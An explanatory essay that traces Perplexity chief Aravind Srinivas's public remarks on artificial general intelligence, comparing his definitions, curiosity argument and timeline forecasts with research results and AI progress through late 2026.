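# Aravind Srinivas on artificial general intelligence: his definition, his timelines and his choice to build on other companies' models

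## Who Srinivas is and where he has spoken about AGI

Aravind Srinivas is an Indian-born computer scientist who runs Perplexity, a San Francisco company whose software answers questions by searching the web and having an AI model write up the results. He did AI research at Berkeley, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI before co-founding the company in 2022. Since early 2023 he has talked publicly, mostly on podcasts, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level. OpenAI and DeepMind both say they aim to build AGI. Perplexity's product runs largely on models other companies train, so Srinivas discusses AGI as a former researcher and a current customer of model developers.

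### From research to a company

Srinivas grew up in Chennai, studied electrical engineering as an undergraduate and took his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*, the host introduces him as a former researcher at DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. Kahn (2025), in the Fortune profile *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI into an $18 billion would-be Google*, reports that the Google and DeepMind posts were internships, one of them a summer at DeepMind's London headquarters. He also interned at OpenAI, and worked there full-time for a year after his doctorate.

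In an early 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *In Search of Truth w/ Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity AI*, he explained why he left. He had long wanted to start a company, and his model was Larry Page, who turned a doctoral project into Google. In 2022 he saw GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and Jasper, a tool for writing marketing copy, earn a lot of money. He also saw OpenAI turn its image generator, DALL-E, from a research model into something anyone could use. These products persuaded him that the field was no longer only for researchers. He added that OpenAI had people better than him at solitary research, and that he thought his own strength was leading a team.

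### Decision Transformer

An interviewer later asked Srinivas to forecast AGI on the strength of Decision Transformer, a reinforcement learning method that he and several colleagues published in 2021. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program acts in an environment and learns to collect as much reward as possible. Older methods either estimate how valuable each situation is or adjust the program's behaviour directly toward higher reward, and both involve a large body of mathematics. Srinivas and his colleagues asked whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, could do the job without most of that mathematics.

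Their method treats a recorded game as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here sₜ is the state of the game at step t, aₜ is the action the player took, and Rₜ is the total reward from step t to the end of the game, rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + …. The network learns from many such records to predict each action from everything before it. To make it play well, the user sets R₁ to a high score, and the network predicts the actions that went with high scores in the records. After every step, the user subtracts the reward just earned from the target. On The Cognitive Revolution, Srinivas compared this to giving DALL-E a caption, with the desired score as the caption and the actions as the picture. He said the method did "reasonably well" on the benchmarks of the time.

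The network's weakness is that it learns from records of past games. If none of them contains a good outcome, asking for a high score does not tell the network how to achieve one. The host, Nathan Labenz, was asking about this problem. He had brought up a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when a single system would pass four set tests, which the site labels "weak AGI". One test is to learn Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game in which rewards are rare and a player has to explore many rooms to find them. Labenz thought the Decision Transformer approach was the most likely way to get there soon, and he wanted to know how long Srinivas, its co-inventor, thought it would take.

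### The answer engine

Srinivas started Perplexity with three co-founders, including Denis Yarats, whom he knew from his doctoral years, and Johnny Ho, a champion competitive programmer. Srinivas first pitched an investor on visual search through smart glasses, and the investor told him to find something smaller. The team then built a tool that turned plain questions into database queries, and demonstrated it on data they had collected from Twitter. They released the web search version on 7 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Srinivas recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had expected the product to be a passing fad, but changed his mind when people kept using it over the Christmas holiday.

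Perplexity's "answer engine" searches an index of web pages that the company has crawled beforehand. When a user types a question, it finds relevant pages and selects the paragraphs that bear on the question. A large language model (a system that learns to produce text from vast amounts of writing) then receives the question and those paragraphs, with instructions to write a short answer and footnote every sentence. Engineers call the general technique retrieval-augmented generation. Perplexity's version is stricter, requiring the model to use only the retrieved text and to tell the user when that text isn't enough. In a Stanford talk that McDowell (2025) published, Srinivas traced this rule to his time at Berkeley, where he said he learned that every sentence in an academic paper needs a citation or an experimental result behind it. He recalled asking what would happen if an AI always had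 to answer that way.

Srinivas listed four ways errors can still occur despite the rule. The model may misread the question or the sources, the index may hold outdated or insufficiently detailed extracts, the system may give the model more text than it can follow, or the search may return the wrong pages. Only the first depends purely on the quality of the model, which is part of why he insists that there is plenty of work to do outside it. At launch the model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which Perplexity paid for by use. By early 2023 the company was quietly running some queries through its own models, and by 2025 it offered models from several companies.

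### Some terms

Srinivas has used more than one definition of AGI. There is no agreed test for it, and definitions differ because people want to measure different things. The Metaculus question uses fixed tests, OpenAI's definition is based on how much economically valuable work a system can do, and other people require original discovery. A system could take over a good deal of office work without ever having a scientific idea of its own, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

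Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general models. Training a model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and using it can too. Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses to work on a question. A quick reply needs little, but working on one problem for a week would need a great deal. Since 2024, Srinivas has tied his hopes for AGI to this kind of prolonged work on a single problem.

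An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Perplexity has sold one since July 2025, when it launched a browser called Comet. According to Kahn, Comet's assistant can read the user's open tabs, send emails, fill in forms and book travel. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Kahn credits Perplexity with being the first company to deploy R1 and show users its step-by-step reasoning. Open weights let a company that does not train frontier models run and adapt a strong model without paying a competitor for access.

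### The statements in date order

- Late February 2023, The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz interviewed Srinivas when Perplexity had about ten employees and $15 million in venture funding. The conversation fell between Microsoft's launch of its new Bing on 7 February and OpenAI's 90% price cut on 1 March, and Labenz mentioned a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, from the same week, which points to the last days of February.
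- 19 June 2024, Lex Fridman Podcast. In a conversation of well over two hours, about twenty minutes went to reasoning, curiosity and the timeline for AGI. The date comes from VoiceRank, an index of podcast appearances.
- October 2024, TEDAI, a TED conference on AI. This was a prepared talk to an audience. Srinivas, in *How AI will answer questions we haven't thought to ask*, argued that better answers make a person's next question matter more.
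- Early 2025, remarks on agents. These were short comments on how soon agents would be dependable.
- June 2025, Stanford's business school. Stanford published the talk on 18 June. A student interviewed him before an audience of future managers, and the part that bears on AGI concerns his decision not to compete with the labs at building models.
- Around the new year 2026, Prakhar Gupta's podcast. This was another long interview, recorded about three years after Perplexity's launch.
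- 23 March 2026, the All-In podcast. VoiceRank lists him on a panel with the heads of Mistral, a French model developer, and of CoreWeave and IREN, two companies that supply computing power for AI.
- 1 July 2026, the Joe Rogan Experience. VoiceRank gives this date for episode 2521. It fits with the Joe Rogan Experience Review, a separate show that discussed the conversation on 7 July and noted that it opened with ancient Hindu texts and lost civilisations before it reached AI.

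### How far to trust the record

Nearly all of this material comes from spoken remarks. Srinivas has not published a forecast with stated probabilities or a paper setting out what he thinks AGI is. He was answering questions as they came, and was sometimes imprecise. In 2023, discussing the Metaculus question, he referred to five criteria moments after Labenz had listed four. In the same interview he described a new research paper on training language models, then admitted that he had not read it in detail. When Fridman asked about the timeline, he said, "Maybe I'm wrong here, nobody knows." Such remarks are decent evidence of what he thought at the time, but not of a considered position. Where two interviews disagree, he may have changed his mind or may have been speaking loosely.

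He also has a company to promote. Kahn reported in July 2025 that investors valued Perplexity at $18 billion while it was still losing money and relying on regular venture capital funding. Perplexity does well if strong models become cheap and interchangeable, and badly if one lab pulls far ahead and keeps its best system to itself. Its product also depends on people wanting to ask questions, the human trait Srinivas praises most. None of this makes him wrong, and he can be candid about his product's flaws. When his Stanford interviewer brought up whether Perplexity is ever wrong, he replied, "More than you think." But his opinions match his interests often enough that they need checking against outside evidence. He was also in an awkward position when Labenz asked whether he trusted OpenAI's leaders with AGI, because he was a former employee whose product ran on their model.

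His stories also change slightly between tellings. In 2024 he told Fridman that the founders, confused about health insurance for their first employee, asked a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, and that its wrong answers led them to citations. In Kahn's version a year later, the founders' prototype answered the insurance questions "really well". The two accounts may describe successive versions of the tool, the first without web search and the second with it. Still, the later account makes a neater founding story, and his recollections of what he used to believe about AI should be read with similar care, since what he said at the time is better evidence.

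The transcripts of Srinivas's podcast interviews have flaws. In the transcript for The Cognitive Revolution, he credits DeepMind's early fame to "Half-Life: Alyx", a video game from 2020, which is evidently a mishearing. In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, "AGI" appears once as "EGI", "RL" (reinforcement learning) as "our rail", and Microsoft's Phi models as "this five models". These errors are easy to spot, but a dropped "not" would be harder to notice. The Rogan transcript has no speaker labels, and because Rogan also has many opinions about AI, a reader has to work out from context who is speaking. Some of Srinivas's other remarks appear only in press reports, which usually leave out the question that prompted them.

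## What he means by AGI, and the place of curiosity

In early 2023 Srinivas thought of AGI mainly in terms of paid work. By mid-2024 his definition was more demanding and required a machine to discover things no expert knows. He has also talked more and more about curiosity, but no single interview makes clear whether he thinks an AGI would need it.

### Paid work

On The Cognitive Revolution, Srinivas called the Metaculus tests "pretty arbitrary". Labenz disliked one of them, the Turing test, because a machine passes by deceiving people into thinking they are chatting with a human. Srinivas thought that anyone watching the Turing test and Montezuma's Revenge was thinking like an academic and would miss what was happening to GDP. Companies were already using language models for marketing, sales, programming, research and data cleaning, work they would otherwise hire someone to do. "And that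 is AGI in some sense to me," he said. He expected an employer who once needed ten programmers to hire three.

He gave OpenAI's definition of AGI from memory as "all remote work that's being done that's economically valuable". The definition in OpenAI's Charter is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates to 2018. His version is stricter in requiring "all" such work instead of "most", but otherwise it is looser. The Charter's definition includes work that can't be done remotely, such as nursing and plumbing, and requires systems to outperform people and be highly autonomous. A model that drafts a sales email when prompted does economically valuable work, but with very little autonomy.

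The models of early 2023 did not meet either version. His remark makes more sense on a graded scale, such as the one METR describes from a 2023 Google DeepMind paper. At the lowest of its five levels, "Emerging", a system only has to match unskilled people at non-physical tasks. Srinivas did not mention such a scale. A few minutes later in the same interview he said "We need to build AGI so that humans can just go back to living", which implies that AGI doesn't exist yet. He was using the word for both the first useful systems and the finished technology.

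His complaint about academic tests is fair if the question is how AI will affect jobs. A program could explore every room in Montezuma's Revenge and still be no use to an employer. But the game rarely gives rewards, so a player has to search without being told what to look for. Of all the tests Labenz listed, it comes closest to measuring curiosity, which Srinivas would soon describe as what AI lacks.

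### A week of research

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024, Srinivas described a conversation with an AI that would feel like talking to Einstein or the physicist Richard Feynman. Someone asks a hard question, and the AI replies "I don't know", researches it for a week and returns with an answer that astonishes them. He called this "the beginning of real reasoning breakthroughs". Shortly afterwards he accepted that people might call such a system an AGI, and he agreed when Fridman spoke of the power of "an AGI type system".

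His test was whether an AI can create new knowledge, at the level of a PhD student whose paper turns out to matter. He wanted progress on practical matters such as the origins of Covid, treatments for Parkinson's disease and the side effects of Ozempic, and did not require a solution to the Clay problems, a set of mathematical questions with million-dollar prizes. In one of his examples from the past, an AI might have told Google's founders to rank web pages by the links between them instead of by their text alone. In another, someone in 2016 might have asked for a far more efficient way to train models and received the design of the transformer. The answer should surprise the person who asked, and the AI should be able to explain why it is true.

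Srinivas ties this standard to inference compute because a trained model's parameters stay fixed while it works. To do a week of research, it has to run the same parameters repeatedly, proposing an idea, looking for evidence, rejecting the idea and trying another. He thinks that once this works, further training matters less than how much computing power someone will spend on the question, so he worries about who can afford it.

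More computation helps only if the model can catch its own mistakes. Suppose it gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. It will finish a 100-step argument correctly about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step argument only about once in 23,000 attempts. If it can correct nine out of ten of its errors, it will finish the 1,000-step argument correctly about 37% of the time.

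Srinivas acknowledged to Fridman that software can check an answer in mathematics or programming, but not a forecast of next quarter's stock market. The origins of Covid present a similar problem, because the evidence conflicts and there is no known answer to check against. His standard therefore requires long work on the kind of question where a model would get the least feedback on its progress.

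### Whether an AGI has to be curious

Srinivas made two remarks in the Fridman interview that seem to conflict. He said that even if an AI could research a question as well as Feynman, and people called it AGI, he saw no sign that it would have Feynman's curiosity, which implies that an AGI could lack curiosity. Less than four minutes later he described the ability he was hoping for as "fluid intelligence", a psychologists' term for reasoning about unfamiliar problems rather than recalling stored knowledge. He included the ability to "ask the right questions and do it in a chain".

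The remarks are consistent if they refer to different kinds of question. A researcher who wants to make a model cheaper to train has to ask which operations use the most compute and whether the model could do without them. Those questions serve a goal that someone has already chosen. Feynman's curiosity, as Srinivas described it, involved choosing the goal, because Feynman was interested in many things that nobody had told him to study. When Fridman suggested that an AI could imitate curiosity by following one related question after another, as Perplexity's users do, Srinivas objected that the user decides which question to follow.

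So his definition of AGI does not include curiosity. An AGI would have to ask good questions in pursuit of a goal, but people could set the goal.

But when Fridman asked what would happen if a million copies of a brilliant AI researcher talked to one another, Srinivas thought they might become an echo chamber unless they held different views of the world. He said it wasn't clear how to arrange that without building in the differences by hand. Fridman took this to mean that someone would have to avoid hard-coding curiosity, and Srinivas said "Exactly". If he meant it, AI systems may need some curiosity of their own to keep producing new knowledge without people, even if they can reach AGI without being curious.

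### The argument for human curiosity

In his TEDAI talk of October 2024, Srinivas put the weight on a person's next question. He has since built that thought into an argument about what will be left for people to do:

1. AI systems solve problems that people set.
2. Choosing a problem is a different ability from solving one.
3. Nothing so far shows that AI systems have the ability to choose.
4. So the choice stays with people, and becomes more valuable as solutions get cheaper.

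He made most of this argument on Prakhar Gupta's podcast around New Year 2026. According to Storyboard18's *AI can solve problems but humans decide what matters, says Perplexity CEO* (2026), he said that no AI system had yet asked a foundational question purely out of curiosity. Somatirtha's *AI Can Solve Problems, Not Ask Them, Says Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas* quotes him as saying, "Did AI pose a question and try to solve it? No." On the Joe Rogan Experience in July 2026, he spoke of a "curiosity premium", the extra value of good questions once answers are plentiful.

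The claim that people set the problems is true of most AI products. A chatbot waits for a user to type something because its makers designed it to, but a developer could just as easily program it to look for problems all day. A problem set by a person can also be broad enough to leave the AI many choices. Srinivas imagined paying an AI $10 million to explore drug design and come back with something amazing. The AI would have to choose the disease, the biological target and the experiments. Many doctoral students get their first problem from a supervisor in much the same way, and Srinivas had made the doctoral student his benchmark for new knowledge.

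Choosing a problem is harder to separate from solving it than his argument suggests. People can do one without the other, as when the mathematician David Hilbert published a list of 23 problems in 1900 and other people solved many of them. But in Srinivas's example of Google, much of the achievement was to change the question from what a page says to which other pages link to it. An AI that made that leap would have shown some of the judgement he reserves for people. If he requires such leaps for AGI, he can't also treat the framing of problems as something AGI would leave to people.

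### Curiosity as a reward

Researchers have tried to build curiosity into machines, and Srinivas knows some of this work. He told Fridman about experiments by Alexei Efros, a Berkeley professor, in which an agent receives no reward from a game and explores by following its own prediction errors. In simplified form, the agent's reward at each step is

rₜ = ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁‖²

where sₜ₊₁ is what the agent sees next and ŝₜ₊₁ is what it predicted. The reward is the size of the error, squared.

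Suppose an agent finds a button that opens a door. It records an open door as 1 and a closed door as 0. At first it predicts 0 when it presses the button, so its error is 1 and its reward, the squared error, is also 1. After some practice it predicts 0.5 and earns 0.25. Later it predicts 0.9 and earns only 0.01, so it does better by going through the door to see something new.

Suppose the room also has a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random, with equal chances. The agent's best prediction is always 0.5, so it gets a reward of 0.25 every time it looks, however long it watches. Once the reward from the door falls below that, the agent will stay in front of the screen. A real screen full of static has thousands of random dots, and each adds to the error, so the reward is much larger. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

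Deepak Pathak, Efros and their colleagues tried to avoid this trap in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). They trained a network to guess, from the views before and after a move, which action the agent had taken. The agent then predicted only the features that helped with this guess, so it could ignore things it couldn't influence, such as leaves moving in the wind. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), a follow-up by Yuri Burda, Efros and others, showed that the method could be defeated by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent a remote control that changed the channel at random. The noise now depended on the agent's own actions, and the agent took far longer to learn to reach the goal.

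Srinivas said Efros had shown that an agent could "complete a whole Mario game or a level" by curiosity alone. The 2017 agent got a little over 30% of the way through the first level of Super Mario Bros. before a pit stopped it. Burda and colleagues trained theirs for much longer, with many copies of the game running at once, and it discovered 11 of the game's 32 levels. Srinivas was therefore right that an agent could complete a level this way, but not that it had been shown to complete the whole game.

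He was also right about why it worked. Game designers put new scenery ahead of the player, so an agent that seeks novelty moves in the direction the designer intended. Dying sends it back to a starting point it has seen many times, which gives it a reason to stay alive. In a laboratory, nobody has arranged the important discoveries so that seeking novelty leads to them.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions instead of for the prediction error itself. In the example above, the agent would earn 0.75 as its error on the door fell from 1 to 0.25, and nothing for watching the screen, where its predictions never improve. This is closer to what a curious person does, but it still gives the agent no sense of what is important, since an agent could keep improving for years by memorising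 a telephone directory. These experiments support Srinivas's claim that nothing has really reproduced human curiosity, though they are old and their agents knew nothing about the world beyond their games.

### Machines that propose research

Language models start with a great deal of knowledge about which questions people have found interesting, and researchers have tested whether they can come up with good questions themselves. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 specialists in language processing. Some wrote research proposals, and others scored them alongside a model's proposals without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas more novel, giving them about 5.6 out of ten, compared with 4.8 for the specialists' ideas. But when the model wrote 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about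 200 were distinct.

An idea can sound original and still turn out to be useless, so in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) the same three researchers had 43 specialists carry out the projects. Each specialist received a randomly assigned idea, from either a person or the model, and spent over 100 hours on it before writing a short paper. Reviewers then scored the papers blind. Scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, erasing the model's earlier lead. This is the best evidence for Srinivas's view that choosing problems is hard for AI, but it covers only one research field and a model released in 2024, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

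Other work from 2025 contradicts his bluntest statement. *The AI Scientist-v2*, by Yutaro Yamada and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes a system that generates a hypothesis, writes the code to test it, runs the experiments and drafts a paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. People had supplied the general theme and picked which papers to send, and workshops are easier to get into than the main conference. Even so, the system posed a question and tried to answer it months before Srinivas said that no AI had.

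Google's AI co-scientist, which Juraj Gottweis and colleagues presented in the same year, works more in the way he describes. A scientist gives it a research goal, and several copies of a language model propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In one case, microbiologists had decided it was worth finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria, and they gave the system that question. Its top hypothesis was that the DNA uses tails from a range of viruses, which the microbiologists had already found in experiments they had not yet published.

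AI systems can clearly produce more research questions than anyone could read. They can also rank them, but in the 2025 experiment the model's most promising ideas did not hold up as well as the human ones. Srinivas may mean something different by curiosity, namely wanting to know the answer. None of these experiments measured that, and it is hard to see how a better set of hypotheses could prove it. When he says that no AI has asked a foundational question "purely out of curiosity", as Storyboard18 paraphrases him, he is making a claim about motive that almost no discovery could disprove.

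But the curiosity premium depends on people remaining better than machines at judging which questions matter, not on their motives. An employer or a funding agency that could buy well-chosen research questions from a machine would have little reason to care whether the machine was interested in them. A few years of progress could end people's advantage. Srinivas said in 2024 that nothing rules out AI reasoning at Feynman's level, and about curiosity he said only that it was "not clear to me yet". In November 2025 he told an audience at the University of Chicago that "Curiosity is uniquely human", according to the Polsky Center's *Fireside Chat with Perplexity AI’s Aravind Srinivas Offers Look into the Future*. He had become more certain, but he did not point to any new evidence there.

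He told Fridman that humans are "deeply curious as a species", but if nearly everyone is curious, curiosity alone won't earn anyone much. The knowledge to recognise a good question, or the free time to pursue it, might be scarcer. He seemed to have time in mind in Chicago, where he said that workflows get in the way of exploration and that an assistant could take them over.

### A convenient view

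All this suits Perplexity well, and Srinivas told Fridman that the company's mission is to cater to human curiosity. In Chicago he cited the company's own research showing that people ask 6 to 18 times more questions when the AI is built into their browser. That increase is good for business, but it is poor evidence of curiosity because a request to summarise an email also counts as a question.

The timing adds to the suspicion, because curiosity became his main theme only after the 2023 interview. In that interview he described Perplexity's aim as being the most "knowledge and truth-centric" company in the world, and talked about raising people's IQ as fast as possible. Perplexity also suggests follow-up questions under each answer, and when he showed these to Fridman, he remarked that Fridman had not been intending to ask them.

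The best reply is that his business doesn't depend on the argument being true. If AI agents began asking their own questions, they would need search results and reliable sources as much as people do, and Perplexity could sell to their owners. Si, Yang and Hashimoto, who had no stake in his company, also found that a model's research ideas looked better on paper than in practice. Their result supports a narrower claim than his, that in 2024 models were worse than specialists at picking research that would work out.

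## How close he thinks AGI is, and how his forecasts have fared

In early 2023, Srinivas came closest to naming a date for AGI when he predicted that AI would pass the Metaculus tests in "maybe two to three years". The three years ended in February 2026 with the question still open. He has been warier of giving dates since, but he has told interviewers what sign of progress he was waiting for and which predictions he doubted, and those statements can also be checked.

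### Four tests and an old video game

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, posed the question under the title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. As Labenz listed the tests on The Cognitive Revolution, a single system has to:

- pass the Turing test;
- score 90% on Winograd challenges, which test whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to (in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", what is too big?);
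- reach the 75th percentile on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages;
- learn Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Labenz thought GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, would pass the first three or come close. The site's median forecast was early 2028, about five years away, and he asked Srinivas whether he would bet on sooner or later. Srinivas leaned toward sooner. He thought one model could certainly have all the other abilities and run fast enough for a real-time game. He saw exploration as the difficulty, and said the whole thing would be doable in one or two years if rewards in the game were not so rare.

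A program that learns by trial and error struggles when rewards are rare. If it must make 20 correct moves before it gets any reward, and it picks each move at random from four, it will succeed about once in a trillion attempts and learn nothing from the failures. Srinivas suggested using language to guide the search, by combining a language model with a system such as DeepMind's Flamingo, which could interpret images. With a model trained on text about keys and doors, the program does not need to discover by chance that keys open doors.

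In October 2025, the median forecast for the question was 17 October 2027. On Metaculus, it was 23 June 2028 in about June 2026 and 3 September 2027 in a later listing. Srinivas's forecast of two to three years was therefore wrong, but his broader answer of "under five" could still come true by February 2028.

The median has moved back and forth, but the latest of these dates is only about half a year earlier than the one Labenz quoted in 2023, even though AI has changed enormously since then. One possible reason is that someone has to run a single system through all four tests, and a lab has little to gain from testing its system on a 1980s Atari game. Srinivas called the criteria arbitrary at the time, and forecasters may now be predicting when someone will run the tests rather than when a system could pass them.

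ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence about exploration. It is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the goal and the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which lets the model keep notes as it plays. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

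These games don't require the split-second timing of Montezuma's Revenge, so the result doesn't settle the Metaculus question. But it does support Srinivas's idea about the method, because a model that learned mostly from text now explores unfamiliar environments well, partly by reasoning about them in words. He identified the right obstacle and a promising way around it, but misjudged either how long the solution would take or how soon anyone would check.

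### The first sign of a new idea

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024, Fridman asked Srinivas to imagine betting $100 million on when the big leaps would come. Srinivas did not name a year. He did not expect "one single moment" and thought progress depended on a few clever breakthroughs in how to use inference compute. He said the time to estimate a timeline would be when an AI first showed a new insight at the level of a PhD student, though not one of the greatest. He thought the systems of 2024 could not do this.

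He gave two human ideas as examples of what he meant. One was PageRank, Google's method of ranking pages by their links. The other was the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which he admired for being practical yet simple at its core. In October and November 2026, OpenAI's models found ways to compute the Fourier transform in fewer operations than the FFT needs, which makes his example an unusually direct test.

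A Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and works out how much of each frequency the signal contains:

Xₖ = x₀ + x₁wᵏ + x₂w²ᵏ + … + xₙ₋₁w⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᵏ

Here the x's are the samples, Xₖ is the strength of frequency k, and w is a fixed complex number whose nth power is 1. Each of the n outputs is a sum over all n samples, so the direct method takes about n² operations. The FFT, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into those in even and odd positions. It transforms each half separately and combines the results in about n operations. Each half can be split again, and after log₂ n rounds of halving only single samples are left. The total is about n log₂ n operations.

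For n = 2²⁰, or roughly a million samples, log₂ n is 20. Ignoring constant factors, the counts are:

| Method | Growth | Operations for n = 2²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | n² | 1.1 trillion |
| FFT, 1965 | n log n | 20,971,520 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | n (log n)^(1 − 10⁻¹³) | 20,971,520, less about 0.000006 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | n √(log n) | 4.7 million |

The exponent in the October row comes from *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026). The saving at this size is a few millionths of one operation. Cook, a consultant in applied mathematics, called the result amazing but of "absolutely no practical value, for now", and wondered whether larger improvements would follow.

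It grew within seven weeks. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains the November result, which halves the exponent of the logarithm, apart from an arbitrarily small extra power. OpenAI also proved that no method can do better in the standard model, where each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Mathematicians had been trying since the 1970s to prove that any explicit transform of this kind needs more than a fixed multiple of n steps. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every line, and an outside blogger rebuilt and rechecked it within a day.

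This far exceeds the first sign Srinivas asked for, which was the work of a good PhD student. A student who found either half of the November result would be famous. By his own rule, the time to estimate a timeline had come by October 2026 at the latest.

The new algorithms have less of what he praised in the FFT. The FFT cut a trillion operations to 21 million, and engineers could program it straight away. For a million samples, the November method could cut the operations by a factor of four or five at most, before counting its constants, which the paper doesn't give. Maier points out that the model also leaves out the time spent moving data in memory, which is most of the running time in real programs. He expects MRI scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT.

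Srinivas also wanted the AI to explain why its answer was true. The October results did badly by that standard. OpenAI released them in a batch of 372, and the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, yet she found OpenAI's paper on it impossible to read without AI. When she put questions to OpenAI's Astra model, though, it pieced together the claims she needed from different parts of the paper.

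A reader can follow the November paper's ideas in outline. The paper replaces a long product of simple steps with a polynomial whose degree grows only as the square root of the number of steps. The polynomial gives wrong values in a few places known in advance, so the method can repair them. After two weeks, it is impossible to tell whether people will one day find this as natural as the FFT.

Srinivas's expectation that there would be no single moment has also held up fairly well, at least for this problem. The Fourier transform result came in stages, with a tiny saving in October, some further constructions that people posted online, and then the large improvement in November. The October release did feel like a moment, though, and Aaronson called it one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics.

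### Prize problems and practical questions

AI has since solved two of the Clay problems, which Srinivas had set aside in 2024. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes waking on 20 November to the news that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in more than 17 million lines of Lean. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, an internal model produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it.

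Srinivas wanted AI to give more insight than the best human doctor could on the practical questions he cared about, such as those in medicine. There is much less evidence that it can do this. One of the more advanced cases is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the drug's biological target and design the molecule. In 2025 the company and its collaborators published a trial of 71 patients in *Nature Medicine*. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost some. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short. People chose the disease, and the result took years of laboratory and clinical work after AI had helped pick the target and design the molecule.

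He seems to have assumed that the practical questions would be easier, or at least would be solved first. The mathematical ones came first because a computer can check a proof as fast as a model can write it, while testing whether a drug slows Parkinson's disease means giving it to patients and waiting. A model that reasons for a week can suggest a better trial or find a pattern in old data, but it can't shorten the years over which the disease develops. Srinivas had himself pointed out that mathematics is easier to check than most things, so he could have concluded that the prizes would be won early.

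### Agents in 2025

In early 2025, several AI companies promised that agents would soon take over whole workplace tasks. Srinivas told people to be sceptical of anyone who said agents would work that year. He didn't define "work", but the best measurement from that year supports his scepticism.

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small website that grades public predictions, marks Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed.

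His scepticism quickly became outdated. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the same index, more than 16 times the best result 13 months earlier. Software engineering had changed sooner. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), forecasters who had expected slower progress, wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April 2026 coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity".

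The index also suits Srinivas's 2023 definition of AGI, which was about economically valuable remote work. Fable 5.2 still fails on more than half of the projects, and Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. These systems are still some way from doing "all remote work", as the definition requires, though anyone extrapolating from 2.5% would have expected them to be much further away.

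Srinivas's advice in 2025 was right for that year but might have left people who followed it badly prepared for 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that experts and the public had mostly expected too little, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months to arrive, which fits the agents well. Srinivas was more cautious on this question than other heads of AI companies, and for about a year he was more accurate.

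Srinivas didn't let his doubt that agents worked yet delay his own plans, and Perplexity launched Comet and its agent that July. The launch is consistent with that doubt if he thought agents were useful for small, supervised jobs but unreliable for anything longer.

### Self-improvement

Fridman and Srinivas also discussed whether an AI could set off an intelligence explosion by training on its own output. Srinivas asked where the new training signal would come from. When a program learns Go by playing against itself, the rules determine who won, so each result gives it new information. A model that marks its own essay has no such independent check and may only reinforce its own mistakes. He accepted that self-improvement might be possible, but as far as he knew nobody was close to achieving it.

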